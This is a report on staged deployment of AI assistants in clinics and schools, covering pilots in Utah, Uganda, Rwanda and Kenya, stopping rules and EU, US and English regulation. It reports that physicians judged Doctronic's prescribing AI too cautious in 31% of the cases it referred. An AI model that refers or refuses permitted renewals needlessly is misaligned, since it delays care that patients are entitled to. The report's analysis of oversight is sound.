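Nobody has published the percentage or the number of cases, though, and agreement is not the same as accuracy. Suppose 50 of 1,000 malaria tests are positive. An AI that called every test negative would agree 95% of the time with a health worker who read every test correctly, yet it would miss every case of malaria. A silent trial should therefore report agreement separately for positive and negative cases, and an expert should check the disagreements and some of the agreements.

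The Ugandan pilot also exposed problems unrelated to the model. Teams did fewer tests than expected, supplies ran short, devices performed poorly and connections failed. It was useful to learn this before anyone depended on the AI.

A Rwandan study has a stronger check on whether the health worker's or the model's decision was right. In *Assessing the potential utility of large language models*, Menon, Shimelash and colleagues (2025) plan to record 800 consultations by community health workers and translate the transcripts into English. They will remove the worker's decision from each transcript and have GPT-4 decide whether to refer the patient. Panels of three Rwandan doctors will judge both decisions against their own consensus, then reassess them using follow-up information from days 5 and 14. The researchers will use the first 10 to 20 transcripts to adjust the model's instructions and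 will therefore exclude those transcripts from the main analysis.

The sample is large enough to detect an improvement of 15 to 20 percentage points in referral decisions, but it is less informative about dangerous misses. If one patient in five needs a referral, the study will include 160 such patients, and a model that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of almost 2%. The study also excludes emergencies.

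Silent mode can't show what people will do with the AI's advice. The AI also can't ask the patient questions, so it depends on what the health worker happened to ask. Silent mode has succeeded if an independent check finds the AI's hidden decisions at least as good as the staff's, none of them would have caused serious harm, and the equipment works even on days with the usual problems.

### Advice to a professional

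In Uganda's next phase, planned for three months, the health teams will see the AI's interpretation. The most useful data to record are each worker's decisions before and after seeing it. If workers change 100 decisions, 70 for the better and 30 for the worse, the advice helps on balance, but someone should look closely at the 30 before use is widened further.

Penda widened its use of software differently, moving from fixed rules to advice on request and then to automatic alerts. Over time, the software covered more illnesses and clinicians saw its advice more often. This order is sensible because a clinic can learn whether the advice is useful before the software starts interrupting clinicians with it.

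When the automatic version went live, Penda kept it in silent mode for clinicians without access. This gave the company a comparison group for the whole study. If a silent phase ends before launch, the live results can be compared only with results from a different season and perhaps different patients.

Penda also treated the first month as an induction period and found a fault that earlier testing had missed. Korom and colleagues report that staff visited every clinic to watch clinicians at work and saw that the advice often arrived too late to use. The software had been fast enough when a few people tested it, but it slowed down when many clinicians sent requests at once. Engineers rebuilt part of it and got the average response time below three seconds. A test on past cases would not have revealed the delay. Nor would a usage report, because clinicians who ignore late advice look much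 the same in the data as those who disagree with it.

If an AI's advice improves decisions, that is enough reason for a clinic to keep using it for advice. Before letting the AI draft decisions, the clinic should also know how often its staff reject bad advice, because people often accept it.

### Drafts that a person approves

At this stage the AI does the work, and nothing takes effect until a professional agrees. Doctronic's pilot began at this stage in January 2026. The AI checks a patient's identity and current prescription, asks about symptoms, side effects and other medicines, and either recommends a renewal or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose.

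The first five months of results, reported in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, are fairly encouraging. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information about the other 9%. A second physician reviewed these, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two thought the renewal appropriate. Where the AI had passed the case on, physicians thought it was too cautious 31% of the time.

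The 97% figure is biased upward because the second physicians looked only at the disputed cases, so their opinions could raise it but never lower it. If they had also reviewed the 91 in every 100 cases that the first physician approved, and had questioned 5% of them, both physicians would have approved only about 86. The reviewers also worked with Doctronic, although the state has started an independent evaluation.

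*Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for the medical licensing board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. That is reassuring if the clinicians were careful, but much less so if they were all approving quickly. One way to check is to have physicians decide some cases before they see the AI's recommendation.

The agreement requires this kind of review for the first 250 patients, but the list of permitted drugs has about 190 entries, an average of about 1.3 patients per drug. The list includes vitamin D as well as blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat, and common, fairly safe drugs could easily fill most of the 250 places. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes a better arrangement, in which doctors review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine. With nine classes on the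 list, that would be 2,250 reviews.

The agreement also lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but it sets no passing score. Completing a set number of renewals is a poor reason on its own to move to the next stage. If doctors had to correct 40 of the first 250 renewals, reaching 250 would not make the AI any safer for the next patient. In two newer Utah pilots, companies need regulators' written approval before they reduce human oversight, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

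### Acting alone within a narrow list

Moving the review from before the decision to after it is the biggest step, because a mistake can then reach someone. If Doctronic's early results held for the next 1,000 patients, with one request each, the AI would renew about 720 prescriptions. Physicians would want more information about roughly 65 of them, but pharmacies would already have those prescriptions.

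Limiting the drugs an AI can prescribe keeps the possible harm small. Nolla's AI can prescribe only eight creams and gels, and only to adults with mild or moderate acne. Its chief executive told the Los Angeles Times that the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The pilot also excludes pregnant patients and those with weakened immune systems, according to Cybernews' *AI can now prescribe acne medication in Utah*. August AI, which also has a Utah pilot, will renew existing prescriptions from a list of about 148 drugs ranked by risk, starting with the safer ones, according to Fox 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*.

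Nolla's oversight loosens in three steps. Physicians approve every prescription for the first 100 patients, review the next 400 patients' prescriptions afterwards, and then check a sample. HealthDay describes the sample as at least 10% of prescriptions, checked once a month. The table assumes a 10% sample, one prescription per patient and reviewers who recognise every error.

| Stage | Prescriptions reviewed | Error rate it rules out if reviewers find none | Chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 |
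|---|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3% | 10% |
| Next 400 patients | 400 | 0.75% | 33% |
| Each 1,000 patients after that | 100 | 3% | 10% |

The first 500 patients are enough to find a common fault, such as often prescribing too strong a gel. That may be all the pilot needs for acne, but 500 patients would be far too few for a drug that can kill.

They are also too small to test the exclusions. If 2% of applicants are pregnant, about ten of the first 500 will be. Even if the app turned away all ten, it could still miss a quarter of pregnant applicants in wider use. A physician who reads the same questionnaire as the AI cannot spot a pregnancy that the patient did not mention, so the company would have to ask again in another way.

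Before a scheme moves from reviewing every case to reviewing only a sample, it should have reviewed enough cases to rule out an unacceptable error rate and contacted patients to ask what happened to them. Nolla's weekly check-ins are a good way to follow up with patients.

### Wider independence with sampled review

Reviewing a fixed percentage of prescriptions gives the least protection when a service is small. With 200 new patients a month, a 10% sample is only 20 prescriptions, and a fault that affected one patient in 20 would have about a one-in-three chance of being missed that month. With 20,000 patients, the sample would be 2,000, probably more than needed. It makes more sense to fix the number of reviews and raise it again whenever something changes.

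Sampling also delays discovery. If physicians review one prescription in ten, a given rare error will reach an average of nine patients unnoticed before a reviewer sees it. Estimating the error rate requires a random sample, but reviewers should also examine every complaint, every hospital admission they hear of and every prescription that a pharmacist questioned. Doctronic labels its renewals as coming from an AI so that pharmacists know to check them, and pharmacists can send any renewal to a physician.

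It is not entirely clear how much review Doctronic's second phase will involve. Under the agreement, physicians review every decision for 1,000 patients after it is made, then 5–10% of decisions each month. Fierce Healthcare, however, describes a 10% sample already in the second phase. If no errors were found, 1,000 reviews would rule out an error rate of 0.3% or higher, while 100 reviews would rule out only a rate of 3% or higher.

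### When to stop or go back

People running a pilot can usually find an explanation for each error as it happens, such as that the patient filled in the form wrongly or the doctor was being fussy. A stopping rule written before the pilot starts makes it harder to dismiss every error this way.

For minor errors, the rule for stopping can be a count of errors. Suppose a clinic would accept a minor error in 1% of cases and reviews 400 cases. It expects four errors and decides to stop at nine. If the true rate is 1%, the clinic has only about a 2% chance of stopping needlessly. If the true rate is 3%, it has about an 85% chance of stopping, often well before the 400th case. Staff can check the count every day without raising the risk of a false alarm, because a count never goes down, whereas a percentage can cross a limit by chance early on and then fall back.

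A single case of severe harm, such as a death or an avoidable hospital admission, should pause the scheme until someone independent has worked out whether the AI contributed. Even if the AI turns out to have had nothing to do with it, finding that out is worth a few days' pause.

These rules depend on prompt reports of harm. Nolla has to report adverse events to the state within 24 hours. Doctronic sends monthly reports and must pass on complaints and any harm it becomes aware of, but its agreement gives no deadline in hours. After about three months, the state said in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Physicians were still authorising every prescription, so this is weak evidence of what the AI would do alone.

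If errors appear during after-the-fact review, the clinic can go back to approving each decision the same day instead of switching the AI off, so patients keep the service. The Doctronic agreement allows the state or the company to end the pilot at any time and for any reason, but it doesn't describe a return to an earlier phase. Without that option, officials may hesitate to act on a moderate problem because ending the whole pilot seems excessive.

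It should also be clear who can stop a pilot. In an April letter, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the Doctronic agreement only afterwards, and asked the state to suspend the pilot. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The state kept the pilot running, pointing out that physicians were reviewing every recommendation, but made some changes, including removing at least one drug from the list. Nolla met the board before its own pilot began, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. This is a clear improvement, because disputes over who may stop a pilot are best settled before anyone is hurt.

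### New versions and new patients

Evidence about one version of a system doesn't automatically apply to the next. After seeing how often Doctronic's AI was too cautious, its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Out of 1,000 requests, the AI would pass about 280 to a doctor, and physicians would judge 87 of those referrals unnecessary. Suppose the tuned version approved all 87, but also approved a tenth of the 193 that did need a doctor. Patients would get 87 renewals faster, but about 19 would get a renewal that a doctor should have reviewed first, and the agreement rate measured before the change would not reflect those errors.

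Utah's officials seem aware of this. They welcomed the caution and said they were not rushing to see it reduced, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the same article, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may change a tool significantly after adoption, with less scrutiny than it got at first.

Retesting can take much less work than the original test. A clinic can run the old and new versions silently on the same 3,000 requests and have physicians review the cases where the two differ. If they differ on 5%, physicians have 150 cases to read instead of 3,000. They should still read some of the others, because both versions may make the same mistake.

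How much retesting a change needs depends on the stakes. The Sierra Leone trial in *Teaching with Gemini* switched Gemini models partway through, which was a modest risk because a teacher led the lessons and could step in. An assistant that prescribes alone should stay on the tested version until the new one has passed, and the contract with the supplier needs to allow that.

Testing should also resume before a service is extended to new patients or new types of drugs. Nolla's advisor hopes to extend the service to children aged 13 and over, and Doctronic hopes to add injectable drugs. A pilot with only adults gives almost no direct evidence about 13-year-olds, who may describe their symptoms differently and may not know their medical history. Testers can skip some of the technical checks for the new group, but they need to use past cases from that group and give it a separate period of prior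 approval.

### What delay costs

The best objection to widening use step by step is that people suffer while the testing goes on. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. After seven months, Doctronic's pilot was still in the first phase.

Delay can do more harm than the risk it avoids. Suppose an assistant would prevent ten cases of serious harm a month, and a silent trial would delay its use by three months. During the trial, 30 people would be seriously harmed whom the assistant would have protected. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance of a hidden fault that would seriously harm 200 people before anyone found it, and that the trial would reveal the fault. The trial would then prevent 40 cases on average, so it is worth doing. If the chance were only 10%, the trial would prevent 20 on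 average and do more harm than good. These numbers are invented, and in practice nobody knows the chance of a hidden fault, but the calculation shows why a stage should end once testers have learned what it was designed to find out.

Patients can sometimes benefit even in the early phases. Doctronic's patients can already get renewals at any hour, because requiring a physician's approval adds a step but doesn't close the service. The early phases mainly postpone the saving in physicians' time. Unfortunately, Utah has put off most measurements of benefit until later phases, so nobody can tell how much benefit is lost to the delay.

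Several clinics testing at once will finish sooner than one. If more clinics want the AI than can start together, they can draw lots for the order. The clinics still waiting then serve as a comparison group, which would not exist if every clinic started at once.

### Two worked plans

Suppose a group of schools wants a mathematics tutor for 12-year-olds, and a network of clinics wants an assistant to renew prescriptions for three common blood pressure drugs. The clinics receive 3,000 renewal requests a month and want to rule out a rate of dangerous approvals as high as one in 1,000.

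| Stage | Mathematics tutor | Prescribing assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Past cases | 1,000 wrong answers from old homework, with factual errors in at most 3 replies; 300 written messages from distressed pupils, all of which must alert staff | 3,000 past requests, plus 300 in which renewal would have been dangerous; no dangerous approvals |
| Silent mode | One week, to check speed and staff alerts | 3,000 live requests; no dangerous approvals |
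| Advice | Teachers use its suggestions for two weeks and say which they would not give a pupil | 1,000 requests; doctors decide before and after seeing the advice, and more decisions improve than worsen |
| Drafts with approval | 500 replies, with no serious error that a second teacher finds and the first missed | 3,000 renewals with no dangerous drafts; in a separate exercise, doctors catch at least 45 of 50 planted errors |
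| Acting alone, narrowly | One term of fractions in 42 classes, with 42 others as a comparison | 3,000 renewals, each reviewed within one working day; patients phoned after two weeks |
| Sampled review | 20 whole conversations per school each month, and a test without the tutor every four weeks | 300 random renewals a month, plus every complaint and known hospital admission |
| Pause if | Tutor classes fall 0.2 SD behind on a test taken alone, or a distressed pupil's message fails to alert staff | One patient suffers serious harm, or reviewers find 25 minor errors in 3,000 renewals |

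The tutor spends little time in silent mode, which is a poor test of teaching because the pupil never sees the replies and nobody learns how she would have responded. Silent mode suits the medical assistant well because the assistant gives a single decision that doctors can compare with their own.

The tutor's main risk is that pupils learn less, and detecting that requires comparing classes, because the tutor's replies won't show it. The Sierra Leone trial had 48 classes and, judging by the width of its confidence interval, could reliably detect only effects of about 0.33 SD or larger. Detecting 0.25 SD would take about 84 classes of the same kind. With 84 classes, a tutor that made no difference would have roughly a 1% chance of triggering the pause on any one test. A tutor that lowered scores by 0.37 SD, the size of the fall in grades at Maryland, would trigger it about 97% of the time.

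The assistant's limit of 25 minor errors is higher than the 15 in 3,000 expected at the acceptable rate of 0.5%. At that rate, the clinics would have about a 1% chance of pausing needlessly. If the true rate were 1%, they would have about an 84% chance of pausing.

The assistant needs 10,000 live requests to get from the start of silent mode to the end of full review. The network would reach that number in less than four months, but a single clinic with 100 requests a month would need more than eight years, so it should join other clinics or keep a doctor approving every renewal. If reviewers find one dangerous approval, even near the end, the count of clean cases restarts at zero, because the repaired assistant is a new version.

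## How do laws and regulators sort these uses by risk?

A school or clinic can choose its own stages for expanding use, but the law requires some checks. In the European Union, these depend mainly on what a product is for. In the United States, software that advises clinicians can fall outside medical device rules if the clinician can review the basis for its advice. The same assistant could therefore need outside approval in the European Union but not in the United States.

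### Education under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, sets four levels of risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. The highest level covers banned uses, such as software that infers pupils' emotions at school, except for medical or safety reasons. High-risk systems, the second level, are legal, but their makers have to meet requirements on testing, documentation and human oversight. Systems at the third level mainly have to disclose that they are AI, and those at the lowest level have no special duties.

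Four uses in education are high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school, university or course
- evaluating what students have learned
- judging which level of education suits a student
- watching for cheating during tests

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) limit the second item to summative assessment, which leads to a grade or qualification, because such assessment can affect someone's education and career. Formative assessment, which helps a student improve, does not make a system high-risk. A tutor that gives hints about fractions is therefore not high-risk, even though it constantly evaluates what a pupil has learned.

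An AI tutor becomes high-risk if its output counts towards a grade. The Commission gives the example of a learning assistant that writes a report on each student at the end of a unit. If the teacher uses those reports when setting final grades, the assistant is high-risk, even though it mostly coaches students.

A system's risk class depends on the purpose its maker intended, but under Article 25 of the Act, an organisation that repurposes a system for a high-risk use takes on the maker's duties. If a teacher pastes essays into an ordinary chatbot and copies its marks into the grade book, the school could unknowingly become responsible for testing the chatbot as an exam marker.

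The line between high-risk and other uses is least clear for a tutor that assesses whether a pupil has mastered a topic and then moves the pupil to the next one. In its draft guidelines, the Commission treats adjusting the difficulty of course materials as ordinary learning support, but choosing the most suitable course or module for a student to take next as high-risk. Many adaptive tutors do something in between.

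Having a teacher approve every mark does not lower an AI marking system's risk class. The European Commission reasons that human involvement can't change what a system is for, and that human oversight is a requirement for high-risk systems, not a reason to exempt them. This seems right, since clinical officers in Kenya often acted on the AI's harmful advice.

Makers can exempt a listed system that does only a narrow or preparatory task, such as averaging marks that teachers have already given. They assess this themselves, and they cannot use the exemption if the system profiles people. One of the Commission's examples is hard to defend. A supervisor suspects a student of cheating in an online exam and asks an AI to confirm or deny it, and the AI reports that the student's typing and mouse movements are consistent with cheating. The Commission would exempt this system because it only improves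 on something a human has already done. But a false accusation harms the student just as much when a human suspected them first, and the AI's report could turn a weak suspicion into a formal investigation.

### Medical software in the EU

A different rule covers medical AI. Under it, an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and EU law requires an outside body to assess that product. For medical devices, the outside body is called a notified body, which a national authority has approved to inspect manufacturers' evidence. Simple Class I devices, which manufacturers certify themselves, are not high-risk, according to RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act*.

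Few clinical assistants would qualify as Class I. Under Rule 11 of the EU's medical device law, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and Class III if they could cause death or irreversible deterioration. The class therefore depends on how severe an error is and whether it can be undone, two of the four properties that determine the stakes.

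Manufacturers object to complying with two laws at once. MedTech Europe's *AI Digital Health Newsletter* reports that the European Parliament supported moving the AI requirements into device law, which would have given companies a single route to approval. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) warned that devices would then keep the "high-risk" label without meaningful high-risk obligations. The Council, which represents national governments, wanted to keep both sets of rules, and its position prevailed.

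The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act in July with a compromise. Medical devices stay under the Act, but the Commission can limit a particular duty where device law already provides equivalent protection. This test is sensible because a company can keep one risk-management file instead of two without losing protection, but the Act's rules on training data have no close equivalent in device law, so removing them would leave a gap.

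The dispute continues in a separate reform of device law. On 3 December 2026, the Parliament's health committee backed removing duplicate requirements for AI devices and asked the Commission for rules tailored to those devices, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wants hospitals to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices.

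### What the Act requires, and from when

The maker of a high-risk system must test it before sale against measures and thresholds chosen in advance to suit its purpose. The Act sets no maximum error rate, so one company might require its exam marker to agree with human examiners on 95% of grades and another 99%. Outside scrutiny of high-risk systems also varies widely. The maker of an exam marker checks its own compliance, whereas a notified body examines the evidence for most medical software.

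Technical standards are supposed to make the requirements more specific. The Commission requested them in May 2023, and the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The European Parliament and Council cited this delay and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for postponing the high-risk rules.

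| Rule | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on emotion recognition in schools | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses in education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that a system already on the market when the high-risk duties for its type take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly. An exam marker launched in November 2027 could therefore avoid those duties for years, although different rules apply to systems meant for public authorities. The exemption suits language models less well than machines such as lifts, which rarely behave differently unless somebody rebuilds part of them. A new version of a model can give different marks while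 the product around it looks the same.

The law professor Vera Lúcia Raposo thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls the July changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only given itself more time. She is right that moving a date doesn't make a requirement clearer or cheaper to meet, but companies could hardly have shown that they met standards that did not exist.

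Under a less noticed change to the training rules, organisations that use AI no longer have to ensure that their staff understand it well enough, but must take measures to support that understanding. The Parliament and Council wanted to ease the burden on smaller firms, but small clinics often have nobody else to catch a mistake.

### The American test: can the clinician check the advice?

In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision support software from the definition of a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) set out the criteria. To qualify, software has to meet all four:

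1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

Software that meets the criteria needs no approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), however serious the illness. An assistant like AI Consult, which comments on a clinician's notes and gives its reasons, might well qualify. In the EU the same product would almost certainly count as a high-risk medical device.

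The FDA revised its interpretation of these criteria on 6 January 2026. Critics, including the current chairman of the Senate health committee, had complained that the agency's 2022 guidance imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). One disputed point was how to treat software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

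Arnold & Porter point out that the FDA has not defined "clinically appropriate". This could matter a great deal because physicians often disagree about the right treatment even when they read the same record. A company that claims only one option is reasonable also helps decide whether its own product needs approval.

Classification also depends on how soon the predicted event would happen. Software that predicts someone's future risk of heart disease from their weight, smoking history, blood pressure and laboratory results can be exempt, but software that predicts an imminent event is a device, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*. This distinction fits the likely harm well, because a doctor who doubts a long-term forecast can order more tests or ask a colleague, but may have only minutes to act on a warning of an imminent heart attack.

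The fourth criterion is a much weaker safeguard because it requires only that clinicians be able to review the advice. They may skip the review or miss errors. The physicians in the dermatology experiment could inspect the AI's sources and still gave up some of their correct answers. The statute does not require a company to measure how many of its product's errors users catch.

On 7 January, the FDA also withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu*. Developers whose software still counts as a device now have less official advice on how to show that it works.

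### Chatbots that patients use

The American exemption covers only advice to health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) confirms that the agency's device policies still apply to device software for patients and caregivers. An app sold to tell parents whether a feverish infant needs to go to hospital would therefore normally be a device. The stricter treatment fits the risk, because a parent is less able than a clinician to recognise bad advice.

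A general-purpose chatbot is harder to classify, because a product's legal status depends largely on what its maker intends it for. A company can describe its chatbot as a source of general information and argue that it isn't a medical device, even if thousands of parents ask it about feverish infants every night. The EU's medical device law also depends on intended purpose, so it leaves a similar gap. Regulators have a good reason for this approach, since otherwise a search engine or an encyclopedia might need approval as a medical device. But a chatbot, unlike either of those, can ask follow-up questions and then recommend what to do about a particular child.

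### The World Health Organization, Kenya and Rwanda

The World Health Organization published nonbinding guidance in 2024 on large multimodal models, which can take in more than one kind of data, such as text and images. The guidance recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve these models for health care, as resources permit. It also calls for independent audits after release of models used on a large scale, with published results broken down by characteristics such as age and disability.

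Countries with few doctors usually have few people who can assess medical software, which seriously limits what regulators can do. Kenya's Pharmacy and Poisons Board and the Rwanda Food and Drugs Authority both sort medical devices, which can include software, into four classes from A (lowest risk) to D (highest). Researchers also need an ethics committee's approval to test an assistant in either country. That approval covers only the study, so a successful trial does not settle whether clinics may keep using the product.

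Regulators with small staffs often save work by relying on decisions made abroad. This approach is less useful for AI assistants than for most medicines. If an assistant is exempt in the United States, there is no FDA assessment to rely on. A European assessment would exist, but it might be based on tests with European patients and well-equipped hospitals. A Kenyan regulator could accept the European assessment of the software's security and documentation and ask for new evidence only on local illnesses, languages and medicines.

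### England's standards for school products

The Department for Education published its safety standards for generative AI in January 2025 and updated them in January 2026, adding sections on cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health and manipulation. Stone King's *The DfE updates its Gen AI product safety standards* links the section on cognitive development to "cognitive offload", which happens when pupils let the AI do their thinking. The standards therefore address the main danger of homework tutors, which the EU's high-risk category largely leaves out.

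The standards make a school's supplier responsible for compliance, even when another company built the underlying model. The school can therefore ask its supplier for evidence and does not have to seek it from a model developer overseas.

The standards are weak on enforcement. They are guidance on what products "should" do, although the education minister Olivia Bailey told Parliament that they set out the safeguards developers "must meet" (Bailey (2026), in *Schools*). The main pressure to comply comes from schools refusing to buy products that fall short. Suppliers also may not always know what is enough to meet the standards. In its *Call for Submissions*, the University of Oxford asks for examples to help show what the standards mean in practice.

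### Three products under these rules

| | Homework tutor | Exam marker | Clinic assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it does | Gives hints; its output does not count towards grades | Proposes marks that count towards a final grade | Comments on a clinician's diagnosis and treatment plan |
| Likely stakes | Low for a wrong hint; high if a pupil mentions self-harm | Medium to high, because a wrong grade can cost someone a university place | High |
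| EU class | Not high-risk, but has to disclose that it is an AI | High-risk | Almost certainly high-risk |
| Who checks it before sale in the EU | Nobody outside the company | The company itself | A notified body |
| US device rules | Do not apply | Do not apply | Exempt if it meets all four criteria |
| English school standards | Apply | Apply if it uses generative AI | Do not apply |

The legal risk class fits the AI exam marker best. One fault could affect every candidate in a year, and an appeal may succeed only after the university has given the candidate's place to someone else. Oddly, though, the company can check its own compliance. An exam board could easily publish a comparison of the AI marker with human examiners on several thousand scripts, including how many candidates would have received a different grade.

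The risk categories fit the homework tutor less well. The European Commission leaves it off the high-risk list because it generally makes no final decisions about a student's education, and because limiting the list avoids unnecessary burdens. That is reasonable for a single hint, but a tutor that does too much of the students' thinking for them can leave a whole year group weaker at algebra, which will affect their grades as surely as a faulty exam marker would.

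Classifying every tutor as high-risk would probably not solve this. A maker could test the accuracy of its tutor's explanations, document everything properly and still never discover that pupils learn less. Requiring regular results from tests that pupils take without the tutor would be cheaper and more useful. The tutor's reply to a pupil in distress needs a separate requirement, such as the alert to safeguarding staff that the English standards call for.

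The European rules match the severity of the harm the clinic assistant could cause, but they may delay a useful product. The American rules let the assistant reach clinicians quickly but rely heavily on them to catch its mistakes. As a middle course, regulators could allow such assistants into use early if clinics measure how often staff reject bad advice.

Neither system adjusts the legal class of such an assistant for the number of people who use it. The World Health Organization's proposed audits come closest to taking that number into account, because they would begin once a model was in use on a large scale.
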